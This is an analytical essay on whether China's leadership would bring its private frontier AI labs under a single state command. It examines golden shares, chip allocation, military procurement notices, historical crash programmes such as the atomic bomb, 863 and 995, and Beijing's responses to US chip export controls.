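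Zhipu can also raise money without the state. In September 2026 it raised about $5 billion in Hong Kong, around $2 billion from new shares and $3 billion from bonds convertible into shares, according to 澎湃新闻's *AI巨头军备竞赛升温* (2026). The money is for the next GLM model and the computing power to train it. Each such sale reduces existing state investors' share of the company and makes Zhipu less dependent on officials for money.

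Moonshot's ownership is harder to trace than DeepSeek's. Alibaba bought a large minority stake in 2024, and most of the other known investors are venture capital firms and technology companies. Moonshot's shareholders invest through a parent company abroad, so the Chinese register of its mainland business does not show who they are. In May, Moonshot was considering moving its legal home to the mainland, which would make its owners as visible as DeepSeek's.

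### Golden shares

A golden share is a stake, usually of about 1 percent, that carries far more rights than its size would normally give. In China a state body typically buys the stake in the subsidiary that runs a company's news or video service, and can then appoint a director. In 2021 a firm owned by three state bodies, including a fund of the Cyberspace Administration, bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A fund linked to the same regulator took 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023.

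The AI fund's stake in DeepSeek is smaller still, but a golden share's power comes from special rights, such as a board seat or a veto, rather than its size. The reported terms let the fund vote and sell its shares freely, but don't mention a director or a veto. On those terms, the stake is an ordinary small shareholding. It looks privileged only because the other outside investors gave up their votes.

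The state holds a real golden share in ByteDance's Beijing subsidiary, which has had a state-appointed director for more than five years. In that time, ByteDance has built the Doubao models, started a price war with Alibaba and Baidu, and hired researchers from its rivals. The director may well have influenced what people can post on ByteDance's apps, which is what these shares are for, but the company has kept competing with other labs. If Beijing took golden shares in DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot after a crisis, it would learn more about their plans and could object to a release. That would give it steering and perhaps some custody, but the three companies would still be training separate models.

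### Who gets the chips

There is no public register of how many AI chips each lab has, so the evidence is a handful of press reports and some inference. Nvidia's and Huawei's chips reach the labs in different ways.

Chinese officials decide which companies may buy Nvidia's chips. Lin writes that Beijing is blocking its companies from buying advanced American chips that they could legally acquire, to push them towards Huawei. Officials appear to grant permission company by company. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the government had cleared ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chip, on conditions that the National Development and Reform Commission was still working out. The government could easily use this process to favour a single lab, but it reportedly approved four competitors, which is not how one would supply a single national programme.

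The commission also does not control every Nvidia chip that Chinese labs use. Lin describes smuggling networks that run through intermediaries in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and labs rent computing power abroad. Officials who tried to allocate the country's chips would first have to find the smuggled ones, and the companies that hold them have reason not to disclose them.

The Information reported that DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partway through the October round because the price of advanced Nvidia chips kept rising and because it wanted cash in hand in case investors lost their enthusiasm for AI. A lab that received its chips from the state would not need to raise more money because chip prices rose.

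Huawei decides which customers get its Ascend chips, subject to officials' instructions. It also trains its own models and sells cloud computing, so the labs that buy Ascend chips depend on a competitor. They have little choice because Beijing restricts Nvidia purchases. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in 2026, to run on Ascend chips.

DeepSeek's new shareholders could matter more for what they can supply than for their votes. Lin reported in June that DeepSeek preferred state-backed investors who could provide computing infrastructure to those who could offer only money, and thinks that scarcity drove this preference more than any wish to please the government. The October round fits his account. Its investors included China Mobile and China Telecom, which run large data centres. SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei, also took part, as did the memory-chip maker CXMT and its chairman.

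The published terms cover money, votes and the right to sell shares. It is unclear whether DeepSeek also got priority for chips or data-centre space. If it did, these companies could put pressure on Liang by delaying the machines he needs for the next training run, even though they cannot outvote him as minority shareholders. Officials could then put pressure on DeepSeek through China Mobile without any change to the company register.

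The state's computing capacity is also growing. The agency that supervises China's central state companies is pushing them to invest more in computing, according to The Cairo Review, and the Five-Year Plan calls for the government to buy and lease computing services. In 2025 officials told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign chips, according to Reuters, so these centres mostly have to use Chinese ones. For now they mainly rent computing power to companies, which widens access to chips. In an emergency, officials would find these machines the easiest to redirect because the owners already answer to the state.

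Chinese chip production is becoming more concentrated, with SMIC under pressure to put Huawei's orders first. The AI labs show little sign of similar concentration. No leading lab is reported to have had to stop training so that another could train more, and three big companies started training large models from scratch in 2026. These newcomers could hardly have started if the government were reserving chips for a favoured lab.

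### What army notices reveal about the labs

The Chinese army publishes some of its purchase notices online, and researchers have used them to find out who sells it AI. CSET has done the most systematic work. Its study published in 2021 found nearly 350 AI-related contracts among the army's public equipment contracts from 2020, and identified 273 suppliers. Most were private companies, and only 8 percent were on American export-control or sanctions lists. A later CSET study covered 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the army awarded in 2023 and 2024. Some 1,560 organisations won at least one contract, but only 338 won more than one.

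On average, each winner received fewer than two contracts in two years. State defence groups and their research institutes were among the most frequent winners, alongside private firms such as iFlytek Digital, which specialises in speech and language technology. The army buys particular products from many sellers and does not appear to rely on a few AI labs.

But the second study ends in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, so it provides little evidence about how the army uses today's models. The best public evidence on that is a 2025 Reuters investigation. Reporters found a dozen army tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

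In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its export blacklist, saying the company was helping to modernise China's military. In June a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, and that it appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the army and the defence industry. In November the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of giving the army technical support for operations against American targets. Alibaba rejected the accusation.

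The 150 mentions do not show that DeepSeek itself worked for the army. When an army hospital asks for a server with DeepSeek installed, the contract goes to whoever sells the server. DeepSeek gives its weights away, so it earns nothing from the sale and may not know about it. Stronger evidence would be a contract that named the company as the supplier, or proof that its engineers had adapted a model for a military unit. The claim that it provided willing support may rest on intelligence of that kind, but the official did not publish any. The memo on Alibaba may also rest on unpublished intelligence, though some military business is more plausible for Alibaba because it is a large cloud company that sells services to many Chinese state bodies.

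Triolo's judgement that Chinese labs are not deeply involved with the arms industry fits the public record, though a claim of no involvement would not. Army units use the labs' models, but nobody has published evidence of an arrangement like Anthropic's with the National Security Agency. Triolo also thinks that China's military would never let a private lab veto how it used a model, and that Beijing would expect labs to cooperate with the state's priorities while leaving them commercially independent.

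Public procurement notices omit classified purchases, which are probably the ones that matter most. They also omit labs that defence contractors may quietly pay for help, and soldiers' use of models downloaded for free. Military use is therefore higher than the notices show. Searching the notices could also exaggerate the labs' part in it, because a search for "DeepSeek" finds buyers who want a well-known product as well as those with a real connection to the company.

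If a lab stopped publishing its best models, military buyers could no longer download them and would have to deal with the lab directly. Chinese procurement rules allow purchases from a single supplier when no other company can do the work, and buyers normally have to explain the choice in a notice. Several such notices naming the same AI lab would be much stronger evidence of military dependence than many more mentions of DeepSeek.

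## State technology projects that followed earlier security crises

China's leaders have responded to foreign security shocks with new technology programmes several times. In the 1950s and 1960s, American nuclear threats and then the loss of Soviet help motivated the nuclear, missile and satellite programme known as Two Bombs, One Satellite. The 863 Programme of 1986 was partly a response to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. After the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China began a secret weapons programme. After Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked details of American surveillance in 2013, Beijing pushed harder to replace foreign computer technology.

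China's leaders put a single body in command of the nuclear weapons program and, as far as outsiders know, of the weapons drive that followed the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They did not put a single body in command of the 863 Program, the high-technology research program launched in 1986, or of the technology efforts that followed the Snowden disclosures in 2013.

| Programme | Shock | Time to a decision | Who was in charge | What it delivered |
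|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Bombs, One Satellite | American nuclear threats, then the end of Soviet help | Weeks to choose the bomb, nearly eight years to create a single command | Central Special Commission under Premier Zhou Enlai | Atomic bomb in 1964, hydrogen bomb in 1967, satellite in 1970 |
| 863 Programme | American missile defence plan, and rival research plans in Europe and Japan | Three years to a proposal, then about eight months to a plan | Groups of scientists, with the physicist Zhu Guangya as overall head | Research in seven fields |
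| 995 Programme | Belgrade embassy bombing | Reportedly an emergency meeting soon afterwards | Leading group under the top leadership | Reportedly anti-ship missiles and other advanced weapons |
| Response to Snowden | Leaks about American surveillance | About eight months | Leading group under Xi Jinping | Laws, a stronger regulator and import substitution |

### The atomic bomb

In the early 1950s China had good reason to fear an American nuclear attack. Du Xiangwan, a physicist who worked on China's nuclear weapons, writes in *“两弹一星”和工程科技的创新发展* (2019) that the Pentagon kept studying the use of atomic weapons during the Korean War. He also cites an American policy document of October 1953, under which the United States would treat nuclear weapons like any other munition in a war with China or the Soviet Union. Washington signed a defence treaty with Taiwan in December 1954. On 15 January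 1955 Mao Zedong chaired the party meeting that decided to build a nuclear industry and nuclear weapons. Du also lists a March 1955 remark by President Eisenhower about small nuclear weapons among the threats, but it came too late to have influenced that decision.

Mao had been interested in the bomb for longer. Shen Zhihua's *蘇聯對中國研製核武器的幫助與制約* (2003) cites a remark Mao made to a guard about his trip to Moscow in the winter of 1949 to 1950, that America and the Soviet Union had the bomb and China could make a few too. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the view of John Lewis and Xue Litai, whose *China Builds the Bomb* is the standard history. According to the essay *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, they argue that Mao wanted a bomb because of nationalism and that American threats explain when he decided to build one.

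China first asked the Soviet Union for help. Two weeks after the decision, Zhou (1955), in *Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session of the Fourth Meeting*, told the government that China was far behind in atomic energy and would catch up with Soviet assistance. That April the Soviet Union promised a research reactor and a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. From 1956 China sent more than 130 scientists to the Soviet bloc's nuclear institute at Dubna, according to the historian Chen Yue (2025), in *举国体制攻坚重大科研任务*. A three-man party group supervised the work.

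In June 1959 the Soviet Union refused to provide the bomb technology it had promised, and in 1960 it withdrew its experts. Zhou announced in July 1959 that China would start from scratch and allow eight years to build a bomb. By then the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of rapid industrialisation, had scattered nuclear research across the country under the slogan that everyone should do atomic science. In 1961 and 1962 the government moved most of this work into a few institutes.

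A Central Committee order of 16 July 1961 assigned the nuclear ministry 86 senior scientists and engineers and 92 managers and officials from the rest of the state, all to arrive before October (*Chinese Communist Party Central Committee Decision with respect to Several Issues*, 1961, Wilson Center Digital Archive). The ministry also received several instrument factories, two technical schools, a team of shaft miners, about 50 medical staff and a trade union sanatorium. Two universities were to set aside departments to train its future staff.

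An equivalent order for AI would name researchers at DeepSeek and Alibaba, assign data centres to a single programme and reserve part of each year's computer science graduates. The 1961 order was simpler to carry out because every factory, school and hospital on the list already belonged to the state, so no one had to issue receipts, pay compensation or persuade shareholders.

China put its atomic bomb program under a single command in late 1962. The nuclear ministry had proposed a two-year plan to test a bomb in 1964, and Mao approved it with a note asking everyone to cooperate. The Politburo then created the Central Special Commission of Zhou, seven vice-premiers and seven ministers. On 29 November, the commission decided to put the atomic bomb ahead of other advanced weapons. According to Chen Yue, the commission could move people, materials and money as needed and check whether ministries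 were carrying out the plan.

The commission ran the work closely, but Mao made the largest decisions himself. In September 1964 it debated when to hold the first test. Zhou (1964), in *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Explosion*, set out the options of testing that autumn, waiting until spring or delaying further to fit better with missile production. Mao chose the early date because, he said, the bomb would scare people. *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, ThePrint's extract from a book by the political scientist Taylor Fravel, adds that a special telephone line linked Zhou's office to the test site and that only eight people were to know the date.

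China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, less than two years after the commission started work, and a hydrogen bomb 32 months later. By Du's count, the Soviet Union took 75 months to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, and France took 102.

It is harder to tell how much of this speed came from the commission. Before the commission existed, the ministry already believed it could test a bomb within two years, and scientists had spent seven years building laboratories, training staff and learning to enrich uranium. Two Chinese scholars cited in the essay on the programme's efficiency conclude that China was on course for a test in 1964 or 1965 even after the Soviet departure. The commission probably removed delays late in the programme, when it needed special materials and parts from many ministries at once. The commission was not an emergency response to the American threats,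 which were almost eight years old by then.

China set other projects aside to concentrate on the bomb. Work on nuclear power, medicine and agriculture stalled or shrank as soon as the weapons program began in earnest, Chen Yue writes. China had also planned to launch a satellite before October 1959, but it put the project on hold that January and revived it in 1965, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research (2024). It launched the satellite in April 1970, more than ten years after the original deadline.

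The bomb programme also needed protection from the rest of the state. According to the essay on its efficiency, Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran it for the army, left technical decisions to scientists and stopped radicals from persecuting them during the Cultural Revolution. The navy's project for submarine-launched missiles had less protection and suffered much more from Mao's campaigns. The same threatened, highly centralised state ran both projects, so centralisation alone doesn't explain why the bomb programme did better.

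### The 863 Programme

On 3 March 1986 four senior scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, that the country had to keep up with strategic technologies abroad. One of them, Wang Ganchang, had worked on the atomic bomb. Two days later Deng wrote that the matter needed a quick decision, according to Liu's *863计划* (2019). The 863 Programme is named after the year and month of the letter.

Deng replied quickly, but his reply came three years after Reagan announced his missile defence plan. More than 200 scientists then spent about half a year debating what the programme should cover, and the leadership issued the final plan on 18 November 1986, according to the Shanghai news site Kankanews. Leaders who thought China was in immediate danger would probably not have allowed such a long debate.

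American and Chinese writers give different accounts of the shock that led to the 863 Program. Fisher, in *THE PLA’S HIGH-TECH FUTURE*, calls the program a response to the US Strategic Defense Initiative. Liu mentions the initiative alongside Eureka, a European research scheme, and a Japanese science plan. The *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, refers only to a worldwide technological revolution and the competition it brought.

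The list of fields mostly supports the Chinese version. The scientists chose biotechnology, space, information technology, automation, energy, new materials and what Xinmin Weekly (2019) calls advanced defence technology. Kankanews lists lasers instead of defence technology, so lasers were probably the part of the programme closest to Reagan's plan. But biotechnology came first on the list, which surprised the biologists, and Deng's instruction was to combine military and civilian work, with priority for civilian work.

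Zhu Guangya, a veteran of the bomb programme, had overall charge of 863, and committees of scientists from different institutes managed each field. No commission of vice-premiers ran the programme. Du, who led the laser group, says it combined competition with cooperation and kept some habits from the bomb years, such as open technical argument and teams drawn from many institutes. Evan Feigenbaum makes a similar argument in his 2003 book *China's Techno-Warriors*, which follows the weapons scientists from the nuclear programme into civilian technology. The scientists brought their way of working with them, but not the Special Commission's power over other ministries.

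Sources also disagree about whether 863 had much money. Xinmin Weekly reports that Wang Ganchang hesitantly asked for 200 million yuan a year and that the leadership approved 10 billion in total. Yet Tai Ming Cheung, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, says in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (2025) that 863 had a shoestring budget. He is comparing it with the Mao-era weapons programmes, and on that comparison he is right. Ten billion yuan over the planned 15 years and 15 themes comes to about 44 million per theme per year. The nuclear programme cost around 10.7 billion yuan in 1957 prices, for essentially one goal and in less than a decade.

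It is difficult to say what 863 delivered, because it aimed to narrow a gap in many fields, and that is much harder to judge than whether a bomb has exploded. Xinmin Weekly credits it with laying foundations for crewed spacecraft, stealth fighters, high-speed trains and 5G, but the state also supported all of these in other ways. Du points to the laser work, which continued despite doubts about whether it should, but he is not a neutral judge of his own project.

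### The weapons drive after the Belgrade bombing

The United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, and killed three people. Washington called the bombing a mistake, but Chinese leaders doubted that such a capable military could make one. The Central Military Commission reportedly held an emergency meeting and decided to speed up work on weapons that could exploit American weaknesses (Kania, 2017, *杀手锏 and 跨越发展*). President Jiang Zemin is said to have told the army to develop whatever the enemy feared most. The resulting programme is known as 995, after the year and month of the bombing.

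Cheung (2023), in *Priorities, Policies, and Budgets for China's Defense Modernization*, told a US congressional commission that a leading small group, a committee of senior officials from several bodies, oversees the 995 programme. The programme has its own five-year plans, and its money comes from outside the published defence budget. In his 2025 report, Cheung adds that the top leadership supervised the work directly and lists anti-ship ballistic missiles, hypersonic systems, anti-satellite weapons and stealth fighters among the programme's projects.

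Kania notes that China has tested or displayed most of these types of weapon but has never disclosed which of them came from the 995 programme. Fisher's early account of a crash weapons programme drew on reports in the Hong Kong press. Cheung's and Kania's later accounts are more detailed, although Kania also qualifies several important points with "reportedly". Beijing very likely sped up work on these weapons after the bombing, but how much authority the leading group had is less certain.

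China's army had worried about its weakness since the Gulf War of 1991, when it saw American forces use precision weapons and computer networks. It was already interested in weapons that could offset American strengths, and after the bombing in 1999 China's leaders chose to "accelerate" their development. Like Mao in 1955, Jiang seems to have used a crisis to pursue something he already wanted.

Beijing kept these bodies after each shock had passed. The Special Commission was still discussing nuclear weapons priorities in 1978 and 1979, according to NDU Press (2015). The 995 group's last known meeting was in December 2014, and Cheung still listed its head among the main decision-makers on weapons in 2023. The mobilisation law requires officials to give up their emergency powers once a threat has gone, but party commissions have no such limit, so one that took charge of AI during a crisis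 would probably stay in charge.

### The response to Snowden

Edward Snowden's leaks in June 2013 revealed that the National Security Agency had hacked networks in Hong Kong and mainland China. The timing was awkward for Beijing because Xi Jinping had just met President Obama in California, according to the South China Morning Post's *Snowden effect changes US-China dynamic on cybersecurity*. In February 2014 China announced a leading group, headed by Xi, on cybersecurity and "informatization", the official word for spreading information technology through the economy and government.

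Wang Yukai, a professor at a state academy for officials, said the group wanted to develop Chinese technology to stop leaks to the United States and eventually replace some foreign products (Zhao, *Leading group to step up cyber security*, China Daily, 2014). Besides this apparent response to Snowden, leaders had other motives. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions the need to settle disputes between agencies, new cyber forces in Japan and South Korea, and Xi's habit of gathering power. *China announces new cybersecurity push* (The Tech, 2014) notes that Xi had already taken charge of new bodies on reform and state security in late 2013.

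The policy of replacing imports also predated Snowden's leaks, which Jamestown Foundation describes as a useful justification for the campaign. Beijing seemed to step up the campaign after May 2014, when the US Justice Department charged five alleged Chinese military officers with hacking.

As a result, the government restricted the use of Western software, which it saw as a security threat, according to MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. The legislature passed a cybersecurity law in 2016, and the leading group became a permanent party commission in 2018, Asia Society reports. The Cyberspace Administration gained much of its authority in these years. Its 2017 paper *Deepening the Implementation of General Secretary Xi Jinping's Strategic Thinking* described the open-ended goal of making China a "cyber superpower".

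Banks, ministries and state companies bought more from Chinese suppliers, many of them private, and those suppliers went on competing. Beijing did not create a central institute to build a Chinese operating system, server or router. Xi led the group personally and had at least as much formal authority over it as Zhou had over the Special Commission, but his leadership did not change this.

### What the single commands had in common

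A clear technical target, no private firms, isolation from foreign suppliers and only one customer all seem to favour a single command.

| Programme | Clear target | Private firms to displace | Foreign help or supplies | Main customer | Single command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Yes | None | Almost none after 1960 | The state | Yes |
| 995 | One military problem, many weapons | Very few | Russian arms, little from the West | The army | Apparently |
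| 863 | No | Very few | Growing | Many users | No |
| Response to Snowden | No | Many | Plentiful | Whole economy | No |
| Frontier AI in 2026 | Only for some uses | Nearly all leading labs | Restricted, but not gone | Whole economy | None known |

The 863 Programme is a reason to doubt that private ownership is the main obstacle to direct state control. In 1986 nearly all advanced research in China took place in state institutes, so the leadership could have put it under one commission without displacing anybody. It chose committees of scientists instead because it wanted progress in seven fields at once and had no single product in mind. The absence of private firms makes a single commission easier to create, but leaders still need a reason to create one.

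A clear target seems to matter more, though Project 995 had one only in a loose sense. It covered weapons from missiles to fighter aircraft, which shared only the purpose of keeping American forces at a distance in a war near China. But a single military would use all of them, and it could specify what it needed and judge whether each weapon was good enough. After the Snowden disclosures, by contrast, every bank, hospital and ministry had its own computers to replace.

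The type of shock may also matter. China's leaders feared an attack in 1955 and saw the Belgrade bombing as a grave danger to national security. Reagan's missile shield was a distant prospect, and Snowden's leaks concerned spying, which every large state expects. If fear of war leads China to put a project under a single command, a clash over Taiwan would be much more likely than chip sanctions to bring AI under one. Four cases are too few to separate this explanation from the others, because both shocks that involved military force also led to projects with only one customer.

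Chen Yue attributes the success of the nuclear programme partly to the planned economy, which let the state move money, materials and people at will. He recommends the new whole-nation system for today's large scientific projects, though the state could not move a private lab's chips and staff as freely.

### How closely AI resembles these cases

AI has some important things in common with the bomb. In both cases, a rival developed the technology first and showed that it was possible. A foreign supplier that helped China learn the technology has become much less willing to sell it. A few experts have most of the necessary knowledge, and a key material is scarce, which was enriched uranium in 1961 and is advanced chips now.

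When China halted civilian nuclear work in the early 1960s, it gave up laboratories and plans, but no customers depended on that work. If it moved most of its AI chips into a single programme now, it would take AI services away from companies and local governments that it has told to use them under the AI Plus plan. That would undo one of the leadership's main economic policies, so the leadership would probably do it only in response to a very serious threat.

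AGI is also a less clear target than the atomic bomb was in 1962, because one test could confirm that the bomb worked, while AGI has no agreed test. Matching a particular American model is a clearer goal, but Chinese labs already pursue it on their own. ChinaTalk reports that in June 2026 Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie predicted a Chinese model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. Leaders who believe such predictions have little reason to create a similar commission, because the Special Commission existed to get ministries to produce something that no one would otherwise have made.

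In ordinary times Beijing's support for AI looks more like 863. The *China x AI Reference list* notes that AI is one of 16 state "mega-projects" running from 2017 to 2030. The science ministry appears to supervise it by inviting universities, institutes and companies to apply for small projects every year or two. The government does not publish budgets, but observers estimate about 50 billion yuan for each mega-project. The AI project seems to have received far less in its early years. For the C919 airliner, part of an earlier set of mega-projects, the state set up a single company, which shows that Beijing can also centralise work on a civilian product. However, an airliner has a clear specification, and China had no private airliner makers to displace.

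Beijing has also pooled effort by setting up about two dozen innovation consortia in fields such as industrial software and computing networks, according to Cheung. State-owned companies lead them, and universities and private firms take part. A consortium for frontier AI would let the state combine some of the labs' research without merging the labs. The labs would probably keep their best ideas to themselves, as rivals usually do in joint projects.

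Of the four cases, Project 995 is the most useful guide to how a crisis could affect Chinese AI. A secret leading group could direct the army's AI work, using requisitioned chips and borrowed engineers, while DeepSeek and Alibaba kept selling to the public. This would consolidate only military AI. Outsiders might learn of it as they learned of 995, from scattered reports and the weapons that appeared later.

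Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk thinks Beijing may already be tempted to return to its old habits of secrecy. She points to the early years of Two Bombs, One Satellite, and to the Third Front, Mao's scheme to hide defence factories in remote parts of the interior. Some bomb scientists could not talk about their work until decades later. She argues that a model is easier to hide than a mine or a factory because nobody outside knows which chips sit in which data centre. Staff would be harder to hide because China has few top AI researchers, most of them know one another, and many have worked abroad. Colleagues and friends would notice if several stopped publishing at once.

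Unlike its predecessors, the current leadership would not have to create a commanding body, because the Central Science and Technology Commission already exists. Cheung sees the commission as a return to the centralised party control of the Cold War. Mao's government took almost eight years after deciding to build a bomb to create the Special Commission, while Xi's could put the existing commission in charge of AI within days. But the labs still compete three years after the commission was created, so its existence is weak evidence of whether leaders want to use it in this way.

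### The bias towards famous successes

People who expect a Chinese Manhattan Project for AI usually cite China's nuclear weapons program, because it succeeded and the party celebrates it. Much of the Chinese evidence comes from celebratory accounts. Du gave his account in a talk for the 70th anniversary of the People's Republic. Chen Yue, writing in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gives much of the credit to the academy's own institutes and says that secrecy still limits what historians can see. Such writers have little reason to dwell on delays, waste or failed projects.

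The less famous projects make state command look less reliable. China launched its first satellite more than ten years late, and its submarine missile program had problems for years. It also developed a neutron bomb, which kills more by radiation than by blast, but as far as outsiders can tell it never deployed one. Some failed projects are presumably still secret, so the true success rate is probably lower than the known one.

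Selecting cases because they produced such programmes also leaves out the shocks that led to nothing comparable. The Gulf War alarmed the Chinese army in 1991 and led to a long modernisation effort, but China is not known to have set up an emergency command. In 2017 the first Trump administration declared China a strategic competitor, and Beijing concluded that the world was undergoing changes unseen in a century. It responded with more money and a greater emphasis on self-reliance. So far, the drive for home-made chips that followed American sanctions from 2018 also belongs with these cases.

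Two of the four cases produced a single command, but this does not imply a 50 percent chance that the next crisis will. The share would be much lower if one counted every serious security shock since 1949. It would also be lower for civilian technology, because both commands made weapons for the state, their only customer. There is no known case of the leadership responding to a foreign threat by taking a successful commercial industry away from private firms and putting it under a single command. The closest precedent is the takeover of private business in the 1950s, which the party carried out for ideological reasons and partly reversed in the decades after 1978.

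## Beijing's response to chip export controls and to Mythos

Beijing has already faced two shocks like those that might lead it to take over the AI labs. The United States has cut off more and more of China's supply of advanced chips since 2018, and in April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which Chinese officials came to fear as a weapon. Beijing kept the labs separate after both. The chip controls did lead it to pool companies, institutes and engineers in one part of chipmaking, and its reasons for doing so help explain why it has not done the same with AI.

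### American chip controls since 2018

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies for seven years from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, because it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE could not build its products without American parts and stopped its main operations within a month. President Trump lifted the ban that July in return for a $1 billion fine and new management. Huawei lost its American suppliers in May 2019. In 2020 Washington also stopped foreign factories from using American tools to make chips for Huawei, so the company lost access to TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

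Those measures punished individual companies, but in October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China. The restrictions were meant to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a year later to tighten them.

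| Date | American measure | Beijing's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Ban on supplying ZTE, lifted in July | Talks with Washington |
| May 2019 to August 2020 | Huawei loses American parts, then TSMC | Second national chip fund, tax breaks for chipmakers |
| October 2022 | Limits on AI chips and chipmaking tools for all of China | Trade complaint, then limits on the American chipmaker Micron and on exports of two chip metals |
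| October 2023 | Limits on slower AI chips and on Chinese firms' purchases abroad | Third national chip fund |
| April to July 2025 | Nvidia's H20 chip blocked, then allowed again | Officials question Nvidia about security and discourage purchases |
| September 2025 | Blacklist extended to companies' subsidiaries | Broad controls on rare earths |
| January 2026 | Nvidia's H200 chip allowed case by case | Permission to buy, one company at a time |
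| November 2026 | Limits on chips that Chinese firms rent abroad | Threat of countermeasures |

Washington has loosened the controls as well as tightened them. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and in October 2025 it announced new limits on exporting them in response to the rule on subsidiaries. Within weeks both governments backed down, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended its rule until 9 November 2026. The Trump administration never enforced the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in its last days. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse exports of the H200 and had them review each application individually. Chinese leaders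 therefore had some reason to think that they could bargain away the next restriction or wait it out. If they expect relief, they are less likely to disrupt a successful industry by taking control of it.

The latest American rule is more serious for Chinese labs than anything since 2022. American controls had covered sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries since late 2023, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But a lab that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them from a data centre in, say, Malaysia that was not Chinese-owned. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for chips in any data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China. The Treasury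 and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence".

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip speed in American rules. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked to work as one. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the limit. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in late 2024, on 2,048 chips of similar speed, and frontier models since then have needed far more computing power. A lab could rent smaller amounts at several unconnected sites, but these would be much better for answering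 customers' questions than for training one large model.

Data centres that already supply Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027, or 90 days, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, and it leaves Chinese chip designers fewer ways to have advanced chips made abroad. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. ByteDance could therefore keep renting chips to recommend videos, but the exemption would not help Moonshot, whose main product is a language model.

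### Money and pressure to buy Chinese

Beijing responded to the chip controls mainly by spending more on its own chip industry. Its national chip fund, often called the Big Fund, began in 2014, four years before the ZTE ban, with about 139 billion yuan. A second phase of about 204 billion yuan followed in October 2019, five months after the Huawei ban, and a third of 344 billion in May 2024. The sanctions expanded an existing policy, much as the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade sped up weapons programs that the army already wanted.

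The Big Fund buys stakes in many chip companies, and provinces and cities back others. Some of the money was wasted. Wuhan Hongxin, a start-up that planned to spend more than 100 billion yuan on factories, collapsed without making a chip, and a local government took it over in late 2020. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators opened cases against the Big Fund's president and several people who had managed its money. State money also helped SMIC make an advanced processor for a Huawei phone in 2023, years after Washington had tried to stop both companies from making such chips.

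Officials have also pushed companies towards Chinese products. In July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export controls. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. That December, Reuters reported that the authorities were requiring chipmakers to use Chinese equipment for at least half of any new capacity.

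When Washington relaxed its rule on the H200, Beijing kept its own restrictions and approved buyers one at a time. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 because China was trying to build up its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He thought China's industry was probably many years behind.

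These choices count against the idea that a chip shortage will push Beijing to merge the labs. That idea assumes that China's leaders badly want the largest possible training run, but if they did, they would let their labs buy every H200 on offer. Instead, they have made the labs' shortage worse so that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers will have customers. Officials may also fear backdoors in American chips or be holding back orders as a bargaining position, and Bessent had an interest in presenting China as far behind. On any of these explanations, though, the leadership ranks something else above the next AI model.

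### The lithography project

Beijing took a different approach to lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and the Dutch government, under American pressure, has never let it send one to China.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine early that year. The team included former ASML engineers, and some recruits worked under false names. The machine produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project, who compared it to the Manhattan Project, thought 2030 was more realistic.

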